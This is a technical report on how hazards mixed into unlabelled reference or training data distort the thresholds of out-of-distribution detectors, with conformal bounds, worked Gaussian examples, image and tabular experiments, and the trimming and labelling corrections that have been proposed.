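# Calibrating out-of-distribution detectors when the unlabelled data contain the rare hazards

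## How a detector decides that an input is unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector works alongside a machine-learning model and flags inputs unlike the data the model learned from. It gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers often train the detector, or choose its threshold, on large collections of unlabelled data, which may already contain some of the rare hazards the detector is meant to catch. The detector can then treat those hazards as normal, and checking it on the same data will not reveal the error.

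A car's camera system is a typical place for such a detector. The car's object-recognition model can only choose labels from a fixed list, such as car or pedestrian. In *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, Du (2025) describes a model trained on BDD-100k, a collection of driving scenes, that labelled a helicopter, with high confidence, as one of its known objects. With an OOD detector, the system could flag the helicopter and hand control to a human driver, as Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) recommend in *Out-of-Distribution Detection* for unfamiliar scenes.

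What counts as unfamiliar depends on the task. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *OpenOOD v1.5* that a photograph of a car is out of distribution for an animal classifier, but a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. When they added blurred and restyled pictures of known categories to the normal test images, every kind of detector they tried had trouble. A detector on a road camera has the same difficulty in fog, when its scores may rise because the road looks different, even though nothing on it is new.

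A normal input (also called "in-distribution", "ID" or "inlier") comes from the distribution that the system's designers had in mind. A hazard (also called "out-of-distribution", "OOD", "outlier" or "anomaly") is a rare input that the detector should flag.

### Scores

The simplest score is computed from a classifier's ordinary output. The last layer outputs one number per category, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) took the largest of these probabilities as the classifier's confidence and treated low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

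Confidence throws some information away. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the overall size of the logits is lost. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, kept it by computing an energy from the logits $f_i(x)$ of an input $x$:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a scaling constant called the temperature, and a higher energy means a more unfamiliar input. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, gave a confidence of 1.0 to a picture from that set and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, which belongs to none of the ten. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, far enough apart to set a threshold between them.

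A score can also measure distance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) takes the features that a network computes just before its last layer, scales them to unit length, and measures how far a new image lies from its k-th nearest training image (the 50th, for CIFAR-10). The greater the distance, the higher the score. If the training images include enough hazards of one kind, a new hazard of that kind will have close neighbours and get a low score.

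### From a score to an alarm

The detector raises an alarm when an input's score exceeds a threshold. In this report, a higher score always means a more unfamiliar input, though some papers use the opposite convention.

Designers usually set the threshold without any examples of hazards. They score a set of normal inputs, called the reference set or calibration set, and pick the value below which a chosen share of the scores falls, often 95%. With 1,000 normal inputs sorted by score, the threshold goes just above the 950th. Sun and colleagues list this independence from unknown data among the advantages of their method, and it is useful because nobody can supply examples of everything that might turn up on a road. However, the approach depends on the assumption that the inputs in the reference set really are normal.

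The alternative is to set the threshold using marked hazards. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark of road scenes in which a detector scores every pixel, by default uses the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of hazards found. Computing F1 requires images in which someone has outlined the anomalies. The benchmark includes such images, but a designer preparing a detector for objects that no one has thought of usually doesn't have them.

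In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) make the reference-set method exact. They rank a new input's score among the scores of a clean reference set and turn the rank into a p-value, a number that is small when the input looks unusual. If the detector raises an alarm whenever the p-value is at most a target α, the chance of flagging a normal input is at most α, averaged over possible reference sets. The method applies conformal inference and works with any score.

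Calibrating an OOD detector means choosing the threshold so that alarms on normal inputs occur at a target rate. Machine-learning researchers also use "calibration" to mean how well stated probabilities match frequencies. In this second sense, a calibrated classifier is right about nine times in ten on the pictures it labels with 90% confidence. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the word this way, for the mismatch between accuracy and confidence. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) note that softmax outputs are usually overconfident and ill-calibrated in this second sense, but they use "calibration dataset" to mean a reference set.

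A classifier's confidence scores can rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones even when they are inaccurate as probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%, which is far too high for a probability. Yet a random digit still received a higher confidence than a random noise image about 90% of the time. A threshold depends only on the order of the scores, so it can work even when the probabilities are wrong. Correcting the probabilities would not help with hazards in the reference set, because the threshold would still be set from the same items.

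### False alarms, misses and a confusing abbreviation

A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags, and its miss rate is the share of hazards that it fails to flag. For a given scoring function, raising the threshold can only lower the false-alarm rate and raise the miss rate.

A false-alarm rate that sounds low may still make a detector useless in practice. Suppose a car's camera takes ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and the detector judges each frame separately. On an ordinary road, a false-alarm rate of 5% would mean 1,800 flagged frames an hour, while a rate of 0.01% would mean about four.

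The meaning of "FPR" (false positive rate) varies across the research literature because it depends on which class is called positive. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) treats normal inputs as the positive class. A false positive in its method, WOODS, is therefore a hazard that passes as normal, and "FPR" is the miss rate. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) follows the same convention for its method, SAL. The conformal papers treat outliers as the positive class, so Bates and colleagues use "FPR" for the probability of reporting a true inlier as an outlier, which is the false-alarm rate.

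The same confusion affects FPR95, the most common benchmark figure. In the WOODS, SAL, energy and nearest-neighbour papers, it is the miss rate when the threshold lets 95% of normal test inputs pass. Novello and colleagues define the similarly named FPR@TPR95 as the false-alarm rate when the threshold catches 95% of the hazards, and Zhang and colleagues also count hazards as positives. A reported 20% could therefore mean that a car's detector misses 20% of hazards while flagging 5% of normal inputs, or that it flags 20% of normal inputs while missing 5% of hazards. From here on, this report uses only "false-alarm rate" and "miss rate" for the two errors, whatever terms the cited papers use, and FPR95 always means the miss rate when 95% of normal test inputs pass.

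In that sense, the figure gives some idea of how good the scores are. Sun and colleagues applied several scores to the same CIFAR-10 classifier and averaged the results over five sets of unfamiliar images. Classifier confidence missed 57.67% of the images, energy 38.02% and the nearest-neighbour distance 29.15%. The order depends on the images, and energy missed fewer photographs of places than the nearest-neighbour distance did. Zhang and colleagues ran nearly 40 methods on larger image collections and also found no single best method.

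The other standard figure is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of hazards caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies across all its possible values. It equals the probability that a random hazard scores higher than a random normal input, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the value stays the same if one swaps the positive and negative classes and reverses the sign of the score, so AUROC avoids the confusion over "FPR". It also does not depend on any one threshold, which is one reason it cannot show that a threshold is badly set.

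### Why designers use data that nobody has labelled

An unlabelled pool is data collected without anyone marking which items are normal and which are hazards. A deployed camera produces such a pool simply by running. Katz-Samuels and colleagues describe this data as abundant and almost free, and say it often matches the conditions of use much better than data collected offline. For a driving system, the pool comes from the vehicle itself, while a curated set of clean images may come from other cities or other cameras.

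Du and colleagues note that collecting labelled examples of hazards is expensive because the range of possible hazards is so large. It is also hard to certify that a large reference set contains no hazards, and *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) describes a perfectly labelled reference set as often unrealistic.

A small clean set is not always enough, because strict false-alarm targets need many reference items. With $n$ reference items, the smallest p-value the conformal method can produce is $1/(n+1)$, so the camera with a target false-alarm rate of 0.01% needs at least 9,999 reference frames before it can raise any alarm. A small set also makes the achieved false-alarm rate less predictable. Novello and colleagues divided more than 530,000 house-number images into 53 clean reference sets of 10,000 and set each threshold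 for a false-alarm rate of 10%. The achieved rate varied from set to set, and the formula they tested against these results implies a typical deviation of about 0.3 percentage points.

More data reduces that kind of error but not the effect of hazards in the pool, because their share stays the same as the pool grows.

### The mixture model

Most of the theory describes a pool with one equation:

$$P_{\text{pool}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,P_{\text{normal}} + \varepsilon\,P_{\text{hazard}}$$

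Each item in the pool is a hazard with probability ε, called the contamination rate (some papers use π), and is otherwise a normal input. The designer does not know which items are hazards. In a pool of a million frames with ε = 0.001, about a thousand are hazards. Katz-Samuels and colleagues credit the model to the statistician Peter Huber, who in 1964 studied how to estimate a quantity when a small fraction of the measurements contain gross errors. In robust statistics, the field that grew from such work, researchers look for estimates that a few bad observations cannot ruin.

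The equation relies on assumptions that may not hold for a vehicle. The normal inputs in the pool must follow the same distribution as those the designer already has, and they won't if the weather or the camera changes. The hazards in the pool may also differ from those the detector will meet later. Katz-Samuels and colleagues allow for this second mismatch and test their method with and without it.

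### Three uses of a pool

"Contamination" has no fixed meaning until one knows what the pool is for.

A designer may use the unlabelled pool as a sample of normal inputs, either as the reference set or as training data that teaches the detector what ordinary inputs look like. Ideally, the pool would then contain no hazards (ε = 0). Bashari and colleagues study the case where the pool is the reference set. Hazards in that set usually raise the threshold, so the detector misses more hazards.

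The pool can instead supply outliers from which the detector learns what to reject, in which case the normal items are the unwanted ones. Liu and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem when they trained a network to give high energy to images from a huge collection scraped from the web. They first had to remove every image that also appeared in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, their normal data. WOODS and SAL don't need a clean outlier collection; they learn from the mixture and a separate set of labelled normal images. A small ε is a handicap for both methods because the pool then contains few hazards to learn from. The error bound that Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove for hazards loosens in proportion to 1/ε. A pool with one hazard per thousand items would be a very poor source of outliers, even though it would be a nearly clean sample of normal data.

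Finally, the pool may be a live stream. Lu and colleagues separate detectors that stay fixed after training from "test-time" methods, which use incoming inputs to improve detection. If a test-time detector updates its model of normal inputs from those it has judged normal, the contamination consists of hazards it has wrongly accepted, and each of these can lower the score of later hazards like it. If it also collects examples of unfamiliar inputs, the contamination in that collection consists of normal inputs it has wrongly flagged. Both shares depend on the detector's earlier decisions as well as on what passes in front of the camera, so unlike ε in the mixture model, neither is a fixed property of the data.

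## Setting the threshold on a reference set that contains hazards

When hazards in the reference set push up the threshold, the detector misses more hazards. It also raises fewer false alarms than the designer asked for. Bashari and colleagues derived a bound on the false alarms and measured both effects on images. Their analysis builds on the conformal p-value.

### The conformal p-value on clean data

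Let the reference set hold $n$ inputs $X_1, \dots, X_n$, and let $s$ be the detector's scoring function, trained on other data. The conformal p-value of a new input is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(X_i) \ge s(X_{\text{new}})\}}{n+1}$$

The p-value's numerator is the number of reference inputs that score at least as high as the new input, plus one for the new input itself. If four of 999 reference inputs score at least that high, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The detector raises an alarm if the target false-alarm rate α is 1%.

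This rule is equivalent to setting a threshold on the score. The p-value is at most α exactly when the new score exceeds the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest of the n reference scores. For 999 reference inputs and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest score, which has nine reference scores above it. A new input therefore sets off the alarm if its score is among the ten highest of the thousand, counting its own.

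If the reference inputs and the new input are all normal, nothing distinguishes the new one (statisticians call such inputs exchangeable), so it is equally likely to have any of the thousand ranks. Its chance of ranking in the top ten is 1%, which satisfies the conformal guarantee. If no scores tie, the chance of a false alarm is never more than 1/(n+1) below α.

The guarantee holds for any score, even a bad one. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that a weak scoring rule can yield valid p-values but few true discoveries. So even with clean data, the guarantee doesn't limit misses. *Beyond Validity* (2026) finds that detection rates can differ by tens of percentage points between set-ups with the same AUROC, because detection depends on how many hazards score above the very high thresholds that strict targets require. Hazards in the reference set also cause harm at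 the top of the ranking, where these thresholds lie.

### How hazards displace normal inputs

Suppose 20 of the 999 reference inputs are photographs of ladders lying in the road, and all 20 score higher than every normal input. A new ladder sets off the alarm only if it ranks in the top ten of the thousand. Its rank among the 21 ladders is random, so its chance of setting off the alarm is 10/21, or 48%. Normal inputs never reach the top ten, so there are no false alarms. If the reference set had contained no hazards, the detector would have caught every ladder.

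Real scores overlap more than this. Lemma 2.2 of Bashari and colleagues covers the general case of a reference set with $n_0$ normal inputs and $n_1$ hazards. Write $t$ for the threshold and $\hat F_1(t)$ for the share of the reference hazards that score at or below it. For a new normal input,

$$P(\hat p \le \alpha) \;\le\; \alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\Big(1 - \alpha - \mathbb{E}\big[\hat F_1(t)\big]\Big)$$

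At most α(n+1) scores, including the new one, can lie above the threshold, and each hazard above it leaves room for one fewer normal score. A new normal input is equally likely to hold any rank among the $n_0 + 1$ normal scores, so its chance of raising an alarm is at most the number of normal scores that can lie above the threshold, divided by $n_0 + 1$. Rearranging this bound proves the lemma.

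If $D$ is the expected share of reference hazards above the threshold, the large bracket equals $D - \alpha$. The false-alarm rate is therefore below the target whenever $D > \alpha$, which is true of any useful detector when α = 1%. Bashari and colleagues assume this condition and expect it to hold when the detector is fairly accurate and the hazards are not adversarial, meaning that nobody has designed them to look ordinary.

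The lemma bounds only false alarms, but the effect on misses follows from it. Contaminating the reference set does not change the scoring function. If the reference set is large and the false-alarm rate is below the target, the threshold must therefore be higher than it would be with clean data, so the detector misses more hazards.

### A worked example

Let normal inputs have scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let hazards have the same distribution shifted up to mean 3. This is a good detector, with an AUROC of 98.3%. If the reference set is large enough for sampling error not to matter, the threshold $t$ solves

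$$(1-\varepsilon)\,Q(t) + \varepsilon\,Q(t-3) = \alpha$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. Solving the equation for α = 1% gives these values:

| Contamination rate ε | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Share of the pool flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 1.00% | 25.0% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 2.35 | 0.93% | 25.9% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 2.48 | 0.65% | 30.2% | 1% |
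| 1% | 2.67 | 0.38% | 37.2% | 1% |
| 2% | 3.11 | 0.09% | 54.5% | 1% |
| 5% | 3.85 | 0.006% | 80.1% | 1% |

One hazard per thousand items in the reference set barely changes the miss rate. One in fifty more than doubles it, and at one in twenty the detector misses four hazards out of five. The AUROC is 98.3% in every row because the scores have not changed.

A pool full of ladders also makes the detector more likely to miss other kinds of hazard, such as a mattress in the road. For a less conspicuous kind that is absent from the pool and has scores centred on 2, the detector would miss 63% with a threshold set on clean data and 87% with the threshold of 3.11. For a more conspicuous kind, with scores centred on 5, the miss rate would rise from 0.4% to 3%.

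### A ceiling on detection

The equation for the threshold also yields a simple limit. The share of the pool that the detector flags is made up of normal inputs and hazards:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\times\text{false-alarm rate} + \varepsilon\times\text{detection rate} = \alpha$$

The first term cannot be negative, so the detection rate is at most α/ε. With a target of 1% and a pool containing 2% hazards, the detector can catch at most half of the hazards like those in the pool. If the pool contains 5% hazards, it can catch at most a fifth. The detection rates in the table for these two pools are 45.5% and 19.9%, close to these limits.

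A better scoring function cannot raise this ceiling. If the mean hazard score rises to 6, hazard scores hardly overlap with normal scores, and a clean reference set would give a miss rate of about 0.01%. With ε = 2%, however, the threshold settles at 6.0, in the middle of the hazard scores, and the detector misses half of the hazards. With ε = 0.5%, it misses only about 0.03%, because the threshold stays within the range of normal scores.

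The jump between these two results happens where ε passes α. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) proves that this is the exact breaking point for a related problem, in which a model predicts a number and the conformal method puts an interval around the prediction. The interval's width depends on a threshold on past prediction errors, computed in the same way as an alarm threshold. If ε is below α, contamination can widen the interval only up to a fixed limit, however extreme the bad data are. Once ε reaches α, there is no limit. For the detector above, the paper's formula implies that a pool with ε = 0.5% can never push the threshold above 2.57, but from 1% upwards hazards with high enough scores can push it arbitrarily high.

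Zhang, Zhang and He also tested four milder kinds of contamination on public data sets, with α at 10%. On the first data set, measurements of abalone, the intervals were mostly narrower than when the contaminant was a single extreme value, though in several settings they widened sharply as ε approached α. The breaking point is thus a worst case, and the damage from real hazards depends on how high they score.

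The harm done by a given ε therefore depends on the false-alarm target. In the table, a contamination rate of 0.1% was nearly harmless because the target was ten times as large. Suppose the designer of a road camera wants a false-alarm rate of 0.01% instead. The threshold then flags only 0.01% of the same pool, which contains ten times that many hazards, so the detector can catch at most 10% of them. With hazard scores centred on 3, it would catch 23.6% of the hazards if the threshold were set on a clean reference set, but it catches 9.2% with the contaminated one.

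Hazards can be rare events and still appear in a noticeable share of the frames. If a strange object stays in view for half a minute of an hour's recording, at ten frames a second, it appears in 300 of the 36,000 frames, or 0.8%. A target of 0.01% allows only two recorded frames above the threshold, so at least 298 of the 300 would pass as normal.

### Why the pool's own alarm rate looks right

If an engineer checks the threshold by running the detector over the pool and counting the alarms, the alarm rate will be α, as in the last column of the table, because the threshold was chosen to give that rate on the pool.

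Holding out part of the pool for testing does not help, because a random part contains the same mixture as the rest. Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* that new items from the contaminated mixture are exchangeable with the contaminated reference items. The conformal guarantee therefore holds for the mixture but no longer applies to normal inputs alone.

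Reviewing the alarms could even make the engineer more confident in the contaminated threshold. In a pool of 10,000 images with ε = 2%, 200 are hazards. That threshold, 3.11, flags 100 images, about 91 of them hazards, so the engineer will find that nine out of ten alarms are right. The other 109 hazards are among the 9,900 images that nobody looks at. The threshold from clean data would have flagged about 248 images, 150 of them hazards and 98 normal. Only 60% of its alarms would have been right, but it would have caught about 59 more hazards.

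### Experiments with images

Bashari and colleagues tested the effect with CIFAR-10 photographs as normal inputs. They took the hazards from six other collections in turn: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures, scenes (Places365), and two sets of everyday objects and animals (TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100). The detector was ReAct, which caps unusually large activations inside a network and then computes the energy score. For each collection, they used a reference set of 3,000 images and measured errors on 950 other normal images and 50 other hazards, repeating this over 100 random splits.

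For comparison, the researchers also set the threshold on an ideal reference set containing only normal images. They could build this set because they knew which images were normal, but they call it infeasible in practice. Both versions used the same detector, whose training images contained hazards at the same rate as the contaminated reference set, so any difference between the versions comes from the threshold.

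The table gives averages over the six collections for a target of 1%. The two detection-rate columns are means of the results that the paper lists for each collection.

| Hazards in the reference set | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Detection rate with a clean reference set | Average gain from a clean set | Ceiling α/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 21% | 25% | 1.17 times | 100% |
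| 3% | 0.5% | 16% | 25% | 1.55 times | 33% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 12% | 24% | 1.96 times | 20% |

With a clean reference set, the false-alarm rate stayed at 0.9% or 1%, as the theory predicts. The results with contaminated sets were consistent with the lemma. At 5% contamination, the reference set held 150 hazards and 2,850 normal images. Treating the lemma's bound as an equality and substituting the measured false-alarm rate of 0.4% implies that about 12% of the hazards lie above the threshold, which matches the measured detection rate.

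Even with a clean reference set, the detector missed three quarters of the hazards. Most of the misses at 1% contamination therefore came from the detector and the strict target, and only a few from the contamination. At 5%, contamination halved the detection rate.

Contamination reduced detection most for the hazards the detector recognised best. At 5% contamination, using a clean reference set instead raised detection by a factor of 2.55 for handwritten digits, but only 1.59 for CIFAR-100 images, which look much more like the normal images. More of the digits had reached the top of the ranking, where they displaced other inputs.

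Relaxing the target reduced the loss from contamination. With contamination still at 5%, the gain from a clean reference set fell from a factor of 1.96 at a target of 1% to 1.67 at 2% and 1.45 at 3%. This fits the argument that the effect of contamination depends on the size of ε relative to α.

Bashari and colleagues found the same pattern in three collections of tabular data: space-shuttle measurements, credit-card payments and network traffic. The pattern holds in all nine data sets, but the researchers chose the contamination rates themselves, and a real pool may contain far fewer hazards. The full credit-card collection has 492 frauds among 284,807 payments, a rate of 0.17%. If a bank calibrated on all of it with a target of 1%, the fraud rate would be well below the breaking point. With a target of 0.1%, the bank could catch at most 58% of frauds like those in the collection.

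### When hazards score lower than normal inputs

The effect on the threshold reverses if the hazards in the reference set score low. They fill places at the bottom of the ranking, which lowers the threshold and raises false alarms above the target. In the lemma, this happens when $D$ is smaller than α, that is, when the detector catches a smaller share of the hazards than the share of normal inputs it may flag.

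The driving model that mistook a helicopter for a known object could produce such scores. A detector that relies on the model's confidence would then rate the helicopter as more normal than many ordinary street scenes.

The rise in false alarms is small, however. The detector flags a share α of the pool, and in the worst case every flagged item is a normal input. The false-alarm rate is then α/(1−ε), or 1.05% for a target α of 1% and a contamination rate ε of 5%. When contamination shifts the threshold in the other direction, the miss rate can rise from 25% to 80%, as in the Gaussian example.

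The lower threshold also does little for detection. The reversal occurs only when fewer than 1% of these hazards (for α = 1%) score above the threshold, so the detector misses practically all of them. Cleaning the reference set would not change that, because the problem is in the scores.

### The meaning of "conservative"

Statisticians call a test conservative when it makes fewer false alarms than its target allows. The term comes from a tradition that treats a false alarm as the error to guard against. Bashari and colleagues use the word in this sense for contaminated reference sets, and they regard the loss of detection as a problem to solve. In their opening example, a false alarm means investigating an honest customer for fraud.

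In particle physics, a false alarm can mean announcing a particle that does not exist. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) considers searches in which physicists take a reference set from a range of measurements where they expect no new particle. If events from a new particle leak into that range, they contaminate the reference set. In a simulation with 5% contamination and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate dropped to about 0.9%. Araz and Spannowsky say that the method "fails safe" because contamination can only make a discovery harder to claim, provided that the leaked events tend to score high and were not used to train the detector.

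Araz and Spannowsky's simulation used a generous target, with α equal to ε. By the balance equation, a false-alarm rate of 0.9% implies that about 83% of events of the kind that leaked into the reference set would still set off an alarm. They describe the loss of detection from contamination as modest and bounded, which is fair for that case. It would not be fair for a target of 0.5% with the same contamination, because at most a tenth of such events could then set off an alarm.

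On a road, the same shift in the threshold is dangerous because a missed hazard can kill someone. In the pool of 10,000 images, the threshold from contaminated data gives 89 fewer false alarms than the threshold from clean data, but 59 more misses. On a stream with the same share of hazards, that tradeoff is worthwhile only if a miss does less than about one and a half times the harm of a false alarm.

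A designer may still have good reason to want few false alarms, since a driver who gets too many may stop paying attention to them. But the designer in this example asked for a false-alarm rate of 1% and did not know that the actual rate was 0.09%, or that the detector missed more than twice as many hazards as a result. A designer who wanted a rate of 0.09% could have chosen it deliberately on clean data and would have seen the increase in misses.

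### Corrections that protect normal inputs

Several researchers have worked out how to adjust a conformal threshold for contamination. Most adjustments protect the guarantee for normal inputs, so they either don't improve hazard detection or make it slightly worse.

Clarkson and colleagues study prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers that should include the right one with a given probability, say 90%, called the coverage. For a detector, coverage of clean data corresponds to the share of normal inputs that raise no alarm, or one minus the false-alarm rate. They prove that contamination changes the coverage of clean data by at most ε times $d$, apart from a small term that vanishes as the reference set grows. The factor $d$ is the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of clean and contaminating data, and is at most 1.

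The bound covers error in both directions because it must hold for any kind of contamination. In the Gaussian example with ε = 2%, $d$ is 0.87 and the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 2.7%, but the actual rate is 0.09%. To guarantee that the rate stays within the 1% target, a designer would have to lower the nominal rate by 1.7 percentage points. That is more than the target itself, so the detector would never raise an alarm.

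In 2023, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues published a less drastic correction, which replaces α with α(1−ε) to exactly offset the worst-case rise to α/(1−ε). Zhang, Zhang and He discuss this correction and prove that no larger value would be safe for every kind of contamination, however large the reference set. In the Gaussian example, it lowers the nominal rate from 1% to 0.98% and raises the miss rate from 54.5% to 55.2%. The correction guards against hazards that score low, so it moves the threshold in the wrong direction when they score high.

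To recover the threshold that clean data would give, the designer would have to flag more of the pool. With ε = 2%, that threshold flags 1% of the normal inputs and 75% of the hazards, or 2.48% of the pool. To calculate that figure, the designer needs both the contamination rate and the hazards' scores. If the designer assumed these values and the pool was clean, the false-alarm rate would be 2.48%, about two and a half times the target.

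Clarkson and colleagues make such a correction for classifiers whose reference images include some wrong labels. They tested their method, Contamination Robust Conformal Prediction, on a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs in which human workers had given 40% of the images the wrong label. With a coverage target of 90%, the ordinary method reached 99% coverage and listed an average of 5.5 of the ten categories per image. The corrected method reached 91.7% and listed 2.2.

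The method works because a wrong label is still one of the ten known categories. If we know how often people mistake each category for each of the others, we can reconstruct the scores that correct labels would have produced. Clarkson and colleagues concede that assuming a known noise level is not very realistic, though an upper bound may be available. The designer has no such list of categories for hazards in an unlabelled pool, but can instead delete the most suspicious items, with or without human review first, or collect a small clean reference set.

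## Removing suspicious examples from the reference set

When hazards have pushed the threshold up, the obvious fix is to delete the highest-scoring reference items and set the threshold on the rest. Statisticians call this trimming. Bashari and colleagues tested trimming and two alternatives that use human labels on their six image collections.

Naive-Trim deletes the highest-scoring items without anyone looking at them. In the tests, it deleted exactly as many items as there were hazards in the set, a number a designer would normally have to guess. For Label-Trim, people label the 50 highest-scoring images, and the method deletes only those they identify as hazards. For Small-Clean, people label 50 images chosen at random, and only the normal ones become the reference set.

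Each cell below gives the false-alarm rate, then the detection rate, for a target of 1%. The detection rates are averages over the six collections, calculated from the paper's relative figures and its rates for the untreated set.

| Repair | 1% hazards | 3% hazards | 5% hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% / 21% | 0.5% / 16% | 0.4% / 12% |
| Naive-Trim | 1.7% / 34% | 2.7% / 44% | 3.6% / 50% |
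| Label-Trim | 1.0% / 25% | 1.0% / 24% | 0.8% / 22% |
| Small-Clean | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Clean reference set (ideal) | 1.0% / 25% | 1.0% / 25% | 0.9% / 24% |

### Deleting items without looking at them

With 5% contamination, Naive-Trim caught 4.16 times as many hazards as calibration on the untreated set, but its false-alarm rate was 3.6 times the target. The rate was too high because many of the items it deleted were normal, even though it deleted the right number.

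The size of the error follows from the balance between normal inputs and hazards in the pool. If the designer deletes the top ε of the pool and then flags the top α of the rest, the threshold flags ε + (1−ε)α of the original pool. Setting this equal to the normal inputs and hazards above the threshold gives

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \alpha + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\times\text{miss rate}$$

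For every hazard that scores too low to reach the threshold, Naive-Trim deletes a normal item instead. With ε = 5% and a miss rate of 50%, the formula gives the measured rate of 3.6%. It also reproduces the 2.7% and 1.7% measured at the lower contamination rates.

Naive-Trim's extra detections came from a higher false-alarm rate. With a clean reference set and a target false-alarm rate of 3%, the same detector caught 46% of the hazards, close to the 50% that Naive-Trim caught at a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. A designer willing to accept that many false alarms could have set a higher target instead.

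A better detector reduces the error. In the Gaussian example, where hazard scores centre on 3 and ε = 2%, Naive-Trim would give a false-alarm rate of 1.43% and a miss rate of 21%, against 1% and 25% with a clean set. The miss rate would be 54.5% without trimming, and the remaining error produces extra false alarms, which are less dangerous for a road vehicle than missed hazards. However, the error grows relative to the target as the target becomes stricter. With the same scores, ε = 0.1% and a target of 0.01%, the false-alarm rate would be 0.068%. The road camera would flag about 25 normal frames an hour instead of the four or so its designer had asked for.

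All these figures assume that the designer knows ε. A designer who deletes 5% of a clean pool and then sets a target false-alarm rate of 1% on the rest gets an actual rate of 5.95%. Checking the detector on the trimmed set does not reveal the mistake, because the alarm rate there is still 1%. On fresh data from the same source, the detector flags 5.95% of items, but without labels the designer cannot tell whether the extra alarms are hazards.

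### Labelling the highest scores

Label-Trim avoids this problem by putting the normal items back. This keeps the highest normal scores in the reference set, so normal inputs don't look more ordinary than they are. With 1% contamination, Label-Trim matched the clean reference set. With 5%, it detected 1.79 times as many hazards as the untreated set, compared with 1.96 times for a clean set.

Fifty labels were sometimes too few, because restoring the threshold that clean data would give means labelling roughly every image that scores above it. In a set of 3,000 images with 1% contamination, people must label about 37 images (30 normal and seven hazards), which is well within the budget. The total rises to about 52 with 3% contamination and about 65 with 5%, both over the budget.

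The shortfall was greatest for the hazards the detector recognised best, because more of them ranked at the top of the list. With 5% contamination by handwritten digits, the count is about 79 images, and Label-Trim detected 28% of the digits, compared with 33% for a clean set. With CIFAR-100 images as the hazards, the count is 53, and detection was about 17% with either Label-Trim or a clean set.

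A looser target also requires more labels, because the threshold lies further down the list. At a target of 3% with 5% contamination, people would have to label about 155 images. Fifty labels raised detection by a factor of about 1.2 on average, compared with 1.45 for a clean reference set.

Labelling only the highest scores creates a statistical difficulty. People have examined some reference items because of their scores, but nobody has examined the new input, so the two are no longer interchangeable in the way the conformal guarantee requires. Theorem 3.1 of Bashari and colleagues handles this for a labelling budget of $m$ items, provided that

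$$m \le \alpha(n+1)$$

Let $n_1'$ be the number of hazards left in the set after trimming, $t'$ the new threshold, and $\hat F_1'(t')$ the share of those remaining hazards that score at or below it. For a new normal input, the theorem then gives

$$P(\hat p \le \alpha) \le \alpha + \frac{1}{n_0+1} - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{n_1'}{n_0+1}\Big(1-\alpha-\hat F_1'(t')\Big)\right]$$

This bound is the same as the one for an untreated set, except that it includes only the hazards left after removal and adds a small term for the selective labelling. With 2,850 normal images, that term is 0.035 percentage points.

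The proof compares the real procedure with a hypothetical one that ranks the new input among the reference items and labels one more item. The hypothetical procedure treats the new input like any other, so the usual ranking argument applies to it. Given the limit on $m$, its threshold is never higher than the real procedure's, so its false-alarm rate is an upper bound on the real rate.

For 3,000 images and a target of 1%, the theorem allows only 30 labels, so it does not cover the results in the table, which used 50. In tests on tabular data at a target of 2%, Label-Trim also kept false alarms within the target when the number of labels exceeded the theorem's limit. Bashari and colleagues attribute this to the detector and to hazards not designed to deceive it. The evidence is encouraging, but it covers only hazards of that kind.

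The limit matters because it may allow too few labels. In the Gaussian pool of 10,000 images with 200 hazards, the theorem allows 100 labels at a target of 1%. People would find 91 hazards among the top 100 images, and deleting them would lower the miss rate from 54.5% to 32%, still above the 25% achieved with a clean set. Reaching 25% would take about 248 labels. For the road camera, with 36,000 reference frames and a target of 0.01%, the theorem allows three labels.

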